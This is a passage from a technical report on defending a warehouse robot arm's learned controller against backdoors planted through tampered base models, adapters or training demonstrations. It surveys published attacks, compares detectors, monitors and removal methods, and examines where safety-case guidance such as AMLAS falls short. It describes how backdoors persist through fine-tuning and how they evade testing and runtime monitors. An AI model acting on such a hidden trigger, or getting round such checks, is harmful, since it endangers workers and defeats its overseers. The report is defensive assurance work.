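The team also ran plans from five of the models in VirtualHome, a household simulator, on six everyday tasks. Every model's average success rate was about two to seven percentage points higher after tampering, but success on individual tasks changed much more. Llama-2's success rate fell from 96.9% to 61.5% at working on a computer and rose from 4.7% to 50.8% at watching TV. A tester with both versions might have questioned these changes, although retraining can also shift scores without any tampering. The integrator of the packing arm has only the version it received, so it cannot compare the two.

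Al Nahian and colleagues also had a real robot arm carry out one harmful plan with a toy knife and a toy hand. This showed that a robot could physically follow such a plan, but not how often it would succeed.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

The packing arm's integrator fine-tuned a downloaded base model. The evidence on whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor already in the base model is mixed, but none of it supports relying on fine-tuning to do so.

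*BadVLA* reports that its backdoor survived retraining on new suites of tasks. The retrained models completed 70% to 100% of ordinary tasks, and the attack scored between 71% and 100%. The attack score falls when ordinary performance falls, so the lower scores don't mean that the trigger had stopped working. The scoring formula implies that the retrained models completed almost no tasks when the trigger was present.

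*Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) found that the same attack, BadVLA, persisted much less. After fine-tuning on clean data, its trigger worked in 31.7% of cases on LIBERO, 39.4% on SimplerEnv and 36.6% on real-world tasks. The paper also presents an attack designed to survive fine-tuning, which succeeded in 95.3%, 91.7% and 79.8% of cases in the same three settings. Models tampered with this way completed 95.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 96.4% for standard models.

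Each team had a reason to want its attack to look persistent, and the two may have fine-tuned differently. The disagreement matters little to the integrator, because even at the lower figures the trigger works about one time in three. Training an adapter also leaves every weight of the base model unchanged. Clean packing demonstrations don't include the trigger, so using them doesn't specifically train the adapter to correct the base model's response to it.

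A clean set of demonstrations and a carefully trained adapter therefore don't protect the integrator against a hostile publisher of the base model.

### How far the results carry

Nearly all the high attack success rates come from simulators. In the simulated DropVLA runs, the trigger always appeared in the same place in the image, but on the real arm it shifted as the camera's view changed. Xu and colleagues think this explains much of the fall to 20%. When they moved a purely visual trigger to the centre of the simulated image, its success rate dropped from 99.5% to 0.5%. AttackVLA's 50% on a real arm is more worrying, but that robot completed only 60% of its ordinary tasks, and no integrator would use such an arm in a warehouse. *Inject Once Survive Later* reports the strongest result outside simulation, 79.8% on real-world tasks.

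The models are also small and open, with at most about eight billion weights. These experiments can't show whether larger proprietary models would resist a planted behaviour better or learn it more easily.

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots that run on language models, rates attacks that need full knowledge of the system as the least practical, because they typically represent a malicious insider or a complete leak. BadVLA needs this kind of access, but a base model's publisher already has it, so impracticality is a weaker objection for supply chain tampering. GoBA and DropVLA need less access, because their attacker only adds recordings to the training data, as the vendor of the packing demonstrations could.

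*AttackVLA* warns that ordinary failures inflate an attack's success rate when every failed task counts as a success for the attack. In its own experiments, a tampered SpatialVLA completed only 19% of ordinary tasks in LIBERO's hardest suite, so the attack would score 81% even without a trigger. GoBA's 97.0% and AttackVLA's stricter figures avoid this problem because they count only cases where the robot carries out the attacker's plan, which rarely happens by accident.

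Some published attacks did not reproduce on other models. In AttackVLA, the clearest failures were attacks that feed crafted inputs to an untampered model. One of these froze OpenVLA in 79% of runs, SpatialVLA in 7% and π0-fast in none. Backdoors reproduced more reliably. BadVLA averaged at least 98% on each of the three models, although ordinary failures inflate this kind of score. DropVLA's attack also worked on all three, but all six of its authors also worked on AttackVLA, so this was not an independent replication.

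A model's design can also make it harder to attack. An, Luo and colleagues observe in *FlowHijack* that backdoor attacks built for models like OpenVLA, which produce movements as a string of separate symbols, do not transfer directly to models like π0, which generate continuous motion. They then built an attack for the second type. GoBA, an earlier attack, avoided this problem by changing only the training data, and it worked better on π0 than on OpenVLA.

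Tampering with training data alone can plant a trigger in a model and leave its ordinary performance intact. GoBA and DropVLA both did this within months of an early negative result in *BadVLA*. For comparison, *BadVLA* had tried two simpler kinds of tampering, one of them through training data alone. Both made the model fail every task with or without the trigger, so any test would have exposed the tampering.

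### Looking for the trigger

Dong and colleagues distinguish testing that estimates a system's reliability from testing that tries to find as many failures as possible. Adversarial testing is the second kind. Testers try strange objects, words and situations, and one clear failure is enough to reject a model, no matter how many ordinary tests it has passed.

Careless tampering can be easy to find by adding random words to requests. When Al Nahian and colleagues gave a planner ten crudely chosen trigger words, it also produced harmful plans for up to 71.6% of unrelated words in the same position. At that rate, a tester who tried just two random words would have a 92% chance of finding the tampering. Better-chosen triggers cut the rate to 2.5%, and the tester would then need about 120 words for a 95% chance. Testing that many is still practical, but the tester has to think of adding meaningless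 words. On ordinary requests, even the planner with crudely chosen triggers scored 97.1%.

Testers don't always need to match the trigger exactly to activate a backdoor. DropVLA's backdoor worked just as well when Xu and colleagues changed the trigger's shape, size or transparency, although it mostly stopped working when they moved it to the centre of the image. They suggest tests that make small changes to the scene around critical moments, such as when the arm is holding something, and measure how often the gripper opens.

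A backdoor that works only some of the time takes more trials to find. If the right object makes the arm drop a box only 20% of the time, as on the real Franka arm, a tester who tries that object once will probably see nothing and move on to the next. The tester would need 14 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one drop, and would have to test every other candidate object just as many times.

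The number of possible triggers also grows quickly. Testing 10,000 objects in 100 positions each takes a million runs. AttackVLA's main experiments paired an object with a phrase, and 10,000 objects and 10,000 phrases make 100 million pairs. A trigger need not be visible. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the robot's own state as the trigger, specifically its starting state according to Xu and colleagues. A seven-joint arm with ten settings per joint has 10 million starting poses.

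Robustness tests often use random clutter and poor image quality, but these may do little to reveal tampering. The attacker in *FlipVLA* (2026) aims to keep performance normal when unrelated objects are in view. With heavy noise added to its camera images, BadVLA's tampered OpenVLA still completed 91% of ordinary tasks on average, so it would have passed an image-quality test. Dong and colleagues include robustness in their reliability estimates by checking whether small changes to an input alter the result. A new object on the table usually changes the image far more than those checks cover.

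If adversarial testing finds nothing, the integrator can't apply the rule of three, because hand-picked tests are not random samples of real use. The safety case can claim only that the controller behaved properly for every object, phrase and pose on a stated list, with a stated number of repetitions. This is useful against an attacker whose choices the list covers, but an attacker who can guess or read the list will choose something else.

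Simulation makes much longer lists possible. A trigger that appears once in 10 million boxes takes about 30 million random trials to find with 95% confidence. At one box a minute, a single real arm would need 57 years, while a thousand simulated arms at the same speed would need three weeks. However, a simulator can only present objects and conditions that its builders included, so no number of runs will reveal a trigger that is missing from it. DropVLA's fall from about 99% in simulation to 20% on a real arm also suggests that a backdoor can behave very differently in the two settings. A trigger that depends on a real camera or real lighting could instead work on the real arm and never in the simulator.

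## Whether inspecting a model can show that it is clean

Behavioural tests only cover the inputs that somebody tries, so the integrator may want to examine the packing arm's model directly to support the claim that it contains no hidden behaviour. A clean scan supports that claim only if an untampered model is more likely to pass than a tampered one. The integrator therefore needs to know the scanner's detection rate (the share of tampered models it catches) and its false-alarm rate (the share of untampered models it flags).

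The claim also depends on what counts as hidden behaviour. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report on TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began work on backdoor detection in 2020. They found that models trained without tampering learn shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and that some of these shortcuts work like planted triggers. For example, an untampered packing controller might learn that boxes with a certain logo are always light, and grip them too loosely. A detector that flags this controller would be wrong about tampering, but an attacker could still exploit the weakness by printing the logo on a heavy box.

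### What each kind of inspection needs

| Inspection | Access needed | Assumption | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning files for harmful code | The files | The harm is in code that runs when a program loads the model | An alarm for a file |
| Reconstructing triggers | The model, usually with its weights | The trigger is simple enough to find and has a recognisable effect | A candidate trigger |
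| Examining weights | The weights, often with reference models | Tampering leaves a statistical mark | A score for the model |
| Comparing an adapter with known ones | The adapter and a labelled collection for the same base model | The new adapter resembles those in the collection | A score for the adapter |
| Monitoring internal activations | The running model's internal signals and some trusted normal runs | Triggered runs differ internally from normal ones | An alarm during a run |
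| Watching for unusual actions | The robot's movements and some trusted normal runs | Harmful behaviour is also unusual | An alarm during a run |

File scanning addresses a different problem from the other methods, and a clean scan is no evidence about what the weights make the arm do.

### Reconstructing a trigger

Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that would set off the misbehaviour. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially as the models grew. The integrator can easily check a candidate trigger by showing it to the arm in a simulator. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, since the trigger may lie outside the range it covered. For large language models, Reese and colleagues consider the number of possible inputs too great for the traditional methods.

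Backdoors are also harder to search for in robot controllers than in image classifiers. A search on a classifier can look for a patch that makes it give many pictures the same wrong label. But *TMT* points out that a backdoored controller need not produce any fixed output, because the harmful movement depends on where the arm and the objects are.

Some methods for language models try to avoid the search. A scanner called Trigger in the Haystack has the model generate text without a prompt, in the hope that it will repeat poisoned examples it has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of this idea on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. A vision-language-action model outputs movements, so it could not reproduce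 a visual trigger this way.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that reads a backdoor's trigger from a model's weights without running the model. The method ranks every token (a word or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary by a statistic. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, the top-ranked token came from the trigger phrase. Khilar fixed the rule before building the test triggers, which makes the result more credible. But the result is also compatible with a true detection rate of about 81%, and Khilar describes one kind of failure that the method does not yet fix.

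### Examining weights and comparing adapters

Adapters are convenient to inspect because they are small. *PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced the first dataset of clean and backdoored adapters, along with a classifier that needs only an adapter's weights.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce each adapter to 20 numbers. Several of these describe how the adapter's correction BA spreads its effect over different directions. One is

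E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_r).

The singular values σ measure the correction's strength in each of its r independent directions, and σ₁ is the largest. If a rank-16 adapter spread its effect evenly, E would be 1/16, or about 6%. A simple rule that links a trigger to a response tends to concentrate the effect in fewer directions, which raises E.

For each of three language model families, the team trained a classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. Each classifier correctly sorted all 50 clean and 50 poisoned test adapters. By the rule of three, zero false alarms on 50 clean adapters shows only that the false-alarm rate is below about 6%. The test adapters had the same two kinds of trigger as the training adapters, and the team assumed that the attacker would not try to evade the detector. To copy this method, the packing arm's integrator would need hundreds of robot adapters already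 known to be clean or poisoned.

Weight statistics can also fail on a different base model. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) found a statistic that separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly on a language model with 1.5 billion weights. On a related model with 7 billion, the size of OpenVLA, a random poisoned adapter outscored a random clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 65% is uncertain because the comparison included only four clean adapters. A threshold set for adapters of rank 16 also failed at other ranks, catching no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagging every clean one at rank 32.

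These results match those of Reese and colleagues, who found that weight analysis works best when the models are small and there are many reference models for comparison. They also found that many detectors are extremely sensitive to ordinary training settings such as the learning rate.

Lelle had more success with a detector that runs each adapter on a set of probe phrases and looks for suspicious patterns in the answers. It worked on the larger model without adjustment. Even when none of the probes resembled the trigger, it caught 83% to 87% of poisoned adapters with no false alarms. However, Lelle calibrated it on only 34 adapters, all of them for language models.

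### Monitoring a running robot

Other detectors wait for the trigger to appear. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, monitor an adapter while a language model processes a prompt. The matrix A in the correction BA turns the signal for each token into a short list of numbers, and triggers cause spikes in their size at a few positions. If M is the largest size in the prompt and ā is the average, the detector calculates

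s = M log(1 + M/ā).

When M is 10 and ā is 1, the score s is about 24. If every position has size 10, s is about 7, so the score is highest for isolated spikes. Across 75 adapters, the detector rejected 98.49% of inputs that contained triggers, and Obidov and colleagues describe its error rate on clean inputs as small. The detector assumes that the base model is trustworthy, but the packing arm's integrator can't safely assume that.

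*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for robot models. The monitor estimates the model's uncertainty about each part of the camera image and raises an alarm when the pattern differs from that of clean runs, for instance when the uncertainty becomes almost the same everywhere. In simulation, it detected 1,989 of 2,000 runs with BadVLA's trigger and all 2,000 runs with the attack from *Inject Once Survive Later*, which was built to survive fine-tuning. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for either attack.

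*TMT* re-tests this monitor alongside its own detector, which learns how signals normally change from one layer of the model to the next. The comparison also includes ReDiffuser, FIPER and RND, which were designed to detect unfamiliar situations or failing robots. All the detectors were trained on normal runs of three tasks and tested on different tasks. Each cell gives the share of triggered runs detected, followed by the share of normal runs that raised a false alarm.

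| Detector | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 100% / 0.6% | 83.4% / 8.6% | 73.6% / 0% |
| TrustVLA | 100% / 0.6% | 18.0% / 50.9% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| ReDiffuser | 100% / 4.0% | 15.1% / 0.3% | 22.8% / 0% |
| FIPER | 0% / 1.7% | 5.1% / 1.1% | 26.0% / 0% |
| RND | 1.4% / 8.6% | 0.6% / 37.4% | 16.8% / 30.4% |

TrustVLA's near-perfect results did not extend to GoBA, even though GoBA's trigger is a visible object of the kind that Fu and colleagues set out to detect. The team behind TMT adapted the rival detectors itself and had an interest in its own performing best, so an independent test might show a smaller gap between them. GoBA is probably hard to detect because the robot moves normally while pursuing the wrong goal. On a real robot arm, TMT detected every GoBA run on two new tasks without a false alarm, but so did RND, which uses only the robot's physical state.

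TMT's own figures also have weaknesses. If each box counted as one run, its false-alarm rate of 8.6% would stop an arm that packs 5,000 boxes a day about 430 times a day. With DropVLA, the alarm came an average of 5.7 model requests after the trigger appeared. If the gripper opened as quickly as in Xu and colleagues' tests, it would have dropped the box by then. Selecting which layers to monitor also requires a triggered run that TMT has already detected on a familiar task. Without the part of the detector that relies on this selection, TMT detected only 15.2% of DropVLA runs on new tasks.

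*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports that some hidden behaviours were built to avoid particular detectors, but other behavioural checks still flagged them.

All these monitoring rates are per triggered run or input, while the integrator's claim is about the model. If no trigger appears during the month of testing, even a monitor that catches 99.5% of triggered runs will raise no alarm whether or not the arm has a backdoor, so the lack of alarms is no evidence that the model is clean.

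### How much a clean scan should change one's belief

Suppose the integrator thinks there is a 1% chance that a downloaded adapter has a backdoor. It then runs a scanner that catches 85% of tampered adapters, about the rate that Lelle measured, and for now assume that the scanner never raises a false alarm. If π is the prior probability of a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the probability of a backdoor after a clean scan is

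(1 − d)π / [(1 − d)π + (1 − f)(1 − π)].

With these numbers, it is

0.15 × 0.01 / (0.15 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0015,

or 0.15%. The scan has cut the risk from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 660. That is far more useful than the 10,000 successful test boxes, which lowered the same 1% only to 0.999%.

The suspicion that remains after a clean scan depends heavily on the initial suspicion. An integrator that began with a 20% suspicion, perhaps because the publisher was unknown, would still have a 3.6% suspicion after the same clean scan. The false alarm rate hardly affects the meaning of a clean result, but it matters a great deal when the scanner raises an alarm. If the scanner flagged 5% of clean adapters, an alarm would raise the 1% suspicion to only about 15%, so roughly six alarms in seven would be false.

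The harder problem is that researchers measure d on backdoors they made themselves, while the integrator needs the detection rate for the backdoors it might face. Suppose half of all backdoors are of a kind that the scanner always misses. Even if it caught all the others, a clean scan could lower the 1% probability of a backdoor only to about 0.5%. Running the same scanner again would not help, and a different scanner would help only if it caught some of the backdoors the first one missed. Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, although the benefit varied on new data.

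A safety case can therefore report that a named scanner found no backdoor, along with the scanner's detection rate and the kinds of backdoor used to measure that rate. It should also give the source of its prior probability that the model contains a backdoor, because nobody has measured how common backdoors are in robot models.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that for some backdoors the detection rate cannot usefully exceed the false-alarm rate. They consider a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. The company returns a tampered classifier and keeps a secret key, which lets it change the classifier's answer by altering any input slightly. Let h be an honestly trained classifier and h̃ a tampered one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every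 test T that runs in a practical amount of time,

| Pr[T(h̃) raises an alarm] − Pr[T(h) raises an alarm] |

is negligibly small. In the notation of the base-rate formula, d and f are then practically equal, and the probability of a backdoor after a clean scan is the same as before it.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a backdoor can be added to any classifier without being detectable by customers who can run the classifier but not look inside. The method uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The tampered classifier behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, so finding an input that exposes the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. The method is not designed to hide the signature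 check from someone who reads the weights.

Another proof covers customers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to Random Fourier Features, a method for training a network with one hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed. The company follows the method exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. To tell the tampered network from an untampered one, a customer would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers assume are hard. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for another type of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

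The two proofs establish that an attacker can build undetectable backdoors in certain settings, not that every real backdoor is undetectable. The stronger proof doesn't cover a model like OpenVLA, which has many layers and learns the weights in them. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept, and they expect that backdoors planted by poisoning training data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable. GoBA and DropVLA both plant backdoors this way. The theorems also concern classifiers and small, exact changes to a digital input, whereas the packing arm's input comes from a camera, which would blur an exact pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that error-correcting codes could make the signature version less fragile, so this blurring may not always be an obstacle.

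Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on attackers when the rule that decides what counts as a trigger enters the model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. If training succeeds, the training procedure can learn that rule from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover a working copy of the rule.

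The result is about reconstructing the rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting whether a backdoor exists. It could help investigators after several accidents with the packing arm, when they have examples of what set it off, but the integrator has no such examples before the first accident. A base model's publisher can also write to the weights directly, which the proof does not cover.

### Removing a backdoor

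If detection is unreliable, the integrator might apply countermeasures to every model as though it had been tampered with, but crude ones failed in Fu and colleagues' experiments. Compressing the camera images or adding noise did not weaken two attacks. A method that repairs the weights barely affected BadVLA, and the attack designed to survive fine-tuning still cut the robot's success rate by an average of 60% relative to normal.

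More careful fixes depend on finding the trigger first. TrustVLA looks for a small image region whose removal brings its uncertainty score back to normal, then paints over that region before the model chooses its next movement. On a real arm with the trigger present, this raised successes from 1 in 30 runs to 15 on one task and 24 on another. Without the trigger, the tampered model succeeded in 17 and 28 runs, respectively.

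*TMT* retrains the tampered model to act the same way with and without the trigger. Success with the trigger present rose from almost zero to between 92.2% and 95.5%. The retraining needs examples that contain the trigger, so it could repair a fleet after an incident but can't clean a model whose trigger is unknown. TrojAI's researchers also tried several ways to remove backdoors, and Reese and colleagues conclude that none can guarantee complete removal.

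In some mathematical settings, a backdoor can be removed without being detected. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Its simplest example is a program that adds numbers on a clock face but gets a random 15% of questions wrong. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two answers. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, and the user never has to find out which questions the program gets wrong.

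Addition has a structure that lets a user rebuild one answer from others. The same idea can be extended to machine-learning models without looking at the weights or assuming anything about the attacker's honesty, but only if the correct answers follow a suitable pattern, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. Nobody has shown that the correct movements of a packing arm, as a function of its camera images, follow such a pattern.

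## What safety arguments for machine-learning components say about tampering

The packing arm's model could still contain a backdoor after testing and inspection. But a safety case also makes claims about the training data, the development process and the installation, and checking these claims might expose tampering that the tests missed. The University of York has published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building such a case for a machine-learning component. Applying AMLAS to the packing arm shows which claims would be false if a dataset, base model or adapter had been tampered with.

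### The six stages of AMLAS

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS as a process that runs alongside development. Each stage has an argument pattern, a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation with blanks for the details of a particular system. Engineers fill in the blanks and attach their evidence, and the completed patterns form the component's safety case. Teams have used AMLAS on an emergency brake for cars, a wildfire alarm and a system that recommends sepsis treatment.

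| Stage | Main claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets its share of the system's safety requirements in a defined environment | The five later stages |
| 2. Requirements | The requirements for the model are a valid translation of that share | Expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | The data is good enough to develop and verify the model | Checks of the data against stated criteria |
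| 4. Learning | The development of the model is sufficient | Development log and internal tests |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on inputs absent from development | Independent tests, sometimes mathematical proof |
| 6. Deployment | The requirements still hold once the model runs in the system | Integration tests, checks of the hardware and software, monitoring |

Paterson and colleagues' worked example is a network that recognises road signs for a self-driving car. When a stop sign is within 80 metres on the car's path, the network has to detect it in 95% of video frames. They focus on supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labelled with the right answer. In a footnote, they add that they are mainly concerned with traditional components such as image classifiers, rather than generative models such as large language models.

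The packing arm only partly fits this description. Behaviour cloning is a form of supervised learning in which the demonstrator's movement is the right answer, so engineers can apply AMLAS to the adapter without much change. The base model doesn't fit because it contains a language model. Stage 3 also requires evidence about the data used to develop the model, which the integrator can't supply for the base model even if everyone involved was honest.

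### Requirements and training data

The first two stages produce requirements that determine what engineers look for in the later stages. Every AMLAS case includes requirements for performance and for robustness, which is how well the model performs on inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. For the packing arm, the performance requirement might be fewer than 3 dropped boxes in 10,000, and the robustness requirement might be that this also holds in dim light and with wet or dented boxes. Engineers and domain experts list the conditions they expect to affect the model, so the requirements may not cover a hidden trigger, which can be an object that no expert would expect to matter.

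In Stage 3, engineers judge the data by its relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. Relevance is how closely the data matches the place where the model will work. In the worked example, the images come from Germany, so the engineers have to remove signs that don't apply on British roads. Demonstrations recorded by a hostile vendor would meet the relevance criterion if they used the right arm, camera and boxes.

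A dataset is complete if it covers the listed conditions. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) counts 16,856 combinations of conditions for a road-sign classifier, from 43 signs, 7 times of day, 7 kinds of weather and 8 degrees of obstruction. If the conditions also included which of 10,000 possible trigger objects was in view, the total would be nearly 169 million, so no dataset could cover every possible trigger.

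Balance means that each kind of example appears often enough. In the worked example, the engineers find too many speed-limit signs and drop some of them. A similar count would reveal 200 demonstrations with the same printed mark, but only if someone thought to count marks.

Accuracy offers the best chance of catching poisoned data. In the worked example, people draw a box around each sign by hand, and the engineers check random samples of their work. Suppose the integrator bought 10,000 demonstrations and the gripper opens too early in 200 of them. If a reviewer watches 100 at random, the probability of seeing at least one bad recording is

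1 − (1 − 200/10,000)^100 ≈ 0.87.

If only 20 recordings are bad, the chance that a reviewer sees one is 18%. A reviewer who does see one may take it for an operator's mistake and delete it, leaving the rest in the dataset. To find the trigger, the reviewer would have to search for other recordings with the same error and notice that they all show the same mark. Hawkins and colleagues recommend using several sources of data to avoid systematic errors, but this protects less well against a hostile vendor, because a small share of poisoned recordings can be enough to plant a backdoor.

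Poisoned data is also a more serious problem than a wrong entry in an ordinary database. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that training examples take the place of a written specification for a learned component. Someone who poisons the demonstrations has therefore altered the specification, and a controller that opens its gripper at the printed mark conforms to the altered specification.

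None of the four criteria concerns the people who supplied the data. AMLAS does require a log of how the team obtained and processed the data, and the log for the packing arm would probably name the vendor. The log would help investigators after an accident, but it isn't evidence that the vendor was honest.

### Starting from somebody else's weights

A tampered base model would enter at stage 4. In the worked example, the developers save time by starting from weights that an autonomous truck has already used to interpret its surroundings. They argue that roads look much the same from a truck as from a car, so the old weights should be close to those the car needs and should speed up learning without compromising safety.

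The packing arm's integrator could write the same justification for its base model, which has already learned to pick up objects. That skill is a good reason to expect quick training, but a tampered copy can be just as good at ordinary tasks. The justification doesn't cover who trained the truck's network or whether the file came from them. The integrator also can't count on the later training to remove a backdoor.

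The argument pattern for this stage includes the claims that the type of model, its parameters and the development process were all appropriate. The evidence for each claim is a development log, where developers record their decisions and reasons. Hawkins and colleagues also want the log to justify the choice of software tools. An honest developer could complete this log accurately and still have built on a backdoored base model. The remaining evidence comes from internal tests, which a well-made backdoor is designed to pass.

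### Independent verification

Paterson and colleagues say verification must be independent of development to prevent data leakage, which happens when developers know the verification examples and tune the model to pass them, perhaps unintentionally. Hawkins and colleagues add that the degree of independence should be proportionate to how critical the model is, and may require separate teams or organisations.

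Having an independent team test the model protects against a developer who would hide bad results. It protects much less against a hostile supplier, because the team tests the same tampered model. Keeping the verification data secret from the developers also hides the list of test objects from an attacker who has broken into their files.

Paterson and colleagues want the verification team to gather data with "an adversarial mindset", but they also say the cases should be realistic for the system. Their example is a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. A team that followed this advice would test the packing arm with crushed boxes and bad lighting, but would have no particular reason to try a meaningless sticker.

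Another part of the full guidance would help if a test happened to include the trigger. Hawkins and colleagues describe a network that predicts a vehicle's stopping distance and is safe at every tested value except three isolated points. They suggest gathering more data around those points to find the exact conditions that cause the failures. If the packing team did this after a single odd drop, it would repeat the test with the same objects in view and might find the trigger. A team that only counted drops would record one failure in 10,000 boxes and pass the arm.

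Engineers can sometimes replace tests with mathematical proof. In the worked example, they prove that fog below a certain density doesn't change how the network classifies any image in the verification set. The same proof could hold for a tampered network whose trigger had nothing to do with fog. Paterson and colleagues say these techniques don't scale to the size of many industrial networks.

### Conversion, installation and updates

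In stage 6 of the worked example, the car's computer needs a lighter version of the software, which quantizes the model's weights. Quantization may reduce performance, so the engineers rerun the verification on the car's own hardware. This is also a useful safeguard against tampering between evaluation and installation. Because the rerun tests the converted file, it would reveal a botched conversion or a worse model carelessly substituted for the original, but not a substitute that performs just as well until its trigger appears.

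One claim in this stage comes close to an equivalence claim. It is that no difference between the machine's actual hardware or software and what the developers assumed compromises the safety requirements. Read broadly, this covers a swapped adapter, which is a difference in software. However, the evidence for it is a comparison with a log of assumptions about such things as processors, sensors and software libraries. An engineer who checked the packing arm against this log would notice a newer library but could miss a different set of weights, unless somebody had also recorded the model file's identity.

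The deployment stage applies again to every update. An integrator that follows this rule can't let its robots automatically fetch the latest base model, because nobody would have tested it on those robots. This reduces exposure to silent changes like those in the Mir2k campaign, although a new version might face only the tests the old one passed.

AMLAS also calls for monitoring after installation. While the robot runs, the system compares the model's performance with its requirements and switches to a fallback if necessary. Paterson and colleagues also want people to watch for wider changes that cast doubt on the requirements. Their example is a prostate cancer system whose use revealed a hazard that nobody had identified during design. News of an attack on a model hub could prompt a similar review of the packing arm.

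### Security in the full guidance

The 2025 article does not discuss tampering, but in the full guidance Hawkins and colleagues list security among the requirements a component may have. They say that engineers should treat it as a safety requirement only if it influences "the safety criticality of the ML output". They also name "adversarial behaviours" as a possible cause of erroneous inputs, which engineers have to log and design for.

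By this rule, protecting the packing arm's weights counts as a safety requirement, because altered weights can make the arm drop a heavy box. The argument pattern also allows such a requirement, since engineers may add requirements other than performance and robustness. But the guidance has no worked example of one, and its only reference to adversarial behaviour concerns the inputs to a deployed model. An engineer who copied the examples would produce a safety case that omits hostile suppliers.

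### Methods for whole systems and other kinds of learning

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) set out York's method for complete autonomous systems in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. They start from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, and they leave machine-learning components to AMLAS. They argue separately about operation inside and outside a defined context. This separation doesn't isolate tampering, because a trigger can be an ordinary object found well inside that context.

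SACE may help more with shared models. It assumes a safety process that looks for common causes of failure throughout the design, which could reveal that two supposedly independent channels load the same weights. Although the top claim covers the system's whole life, the guidance covers only activities before deployment. Protection against a tampered update therefore depends on how the operator manages safety afterwards.

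*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends AMLAS to models that learn by trial and error. Such a model produces its own data by acting, usually in a simulator, so plans for training, testing and verification replace the three fixed datasets. The four data criteria apply to the simulator and the training plan. For example, the simulator must reproduce real physics accurately and cover the operating environment. This also makes the simulator another part of the supply chain. If someone altered it to behave wrongly in only one rare situation, it could still appear to meet all four criteria.

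ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification on safety and artificial intelligence for road vehicles. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes the draft as guidance on using safety-related machine learning in vehicles, with a scope that stresses the importance of an assurance case. Paterson and colleagues list it among the guidance that AMLAS has supported. A warehouse arm is outside its scope, so the integrator could borrow from it but not claim to comply with it.

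UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, applies more widely. The National Academies describe it as a tool for developing safety cases that evolve over time and record design decisions, risk assessments, test procedures and ways of reducing risk. Downloading a base model from a public hub is a design decision, so an assessor could reasonably ask why the integrator trusted the publisher.

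The National Academies' advice on attackers is mainly about people who manipulate a model's inputs, for instance with stickers that fool a vision system. The Academies recommend that a separate verification team design such attacks and try them on each component. They also recommend changing image backgrounds and other irrelevant details to check whether a model has learned shortcuts. This test is meant to find accidental shortcuts, but putting random objects in the background might also set off a planted trigger.

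*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) traces unsafe behaviour to weaknesses in the machine-learning model, and those weaknesses to causes such as gaps in the training data or an unsuitable design. Certain inputs, which Burton calls triggering conditions, expose the weaknesses. A hidden trigger is such an input, except that somebody deliberately planted the weakness it exposes. Burton builds on Avizienis and colleagues' account of faults, which includes malicious ones, but the causes in Burton's causal model are all limitations rather than deliberate acts.

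### The security chapter in the IET's guidance

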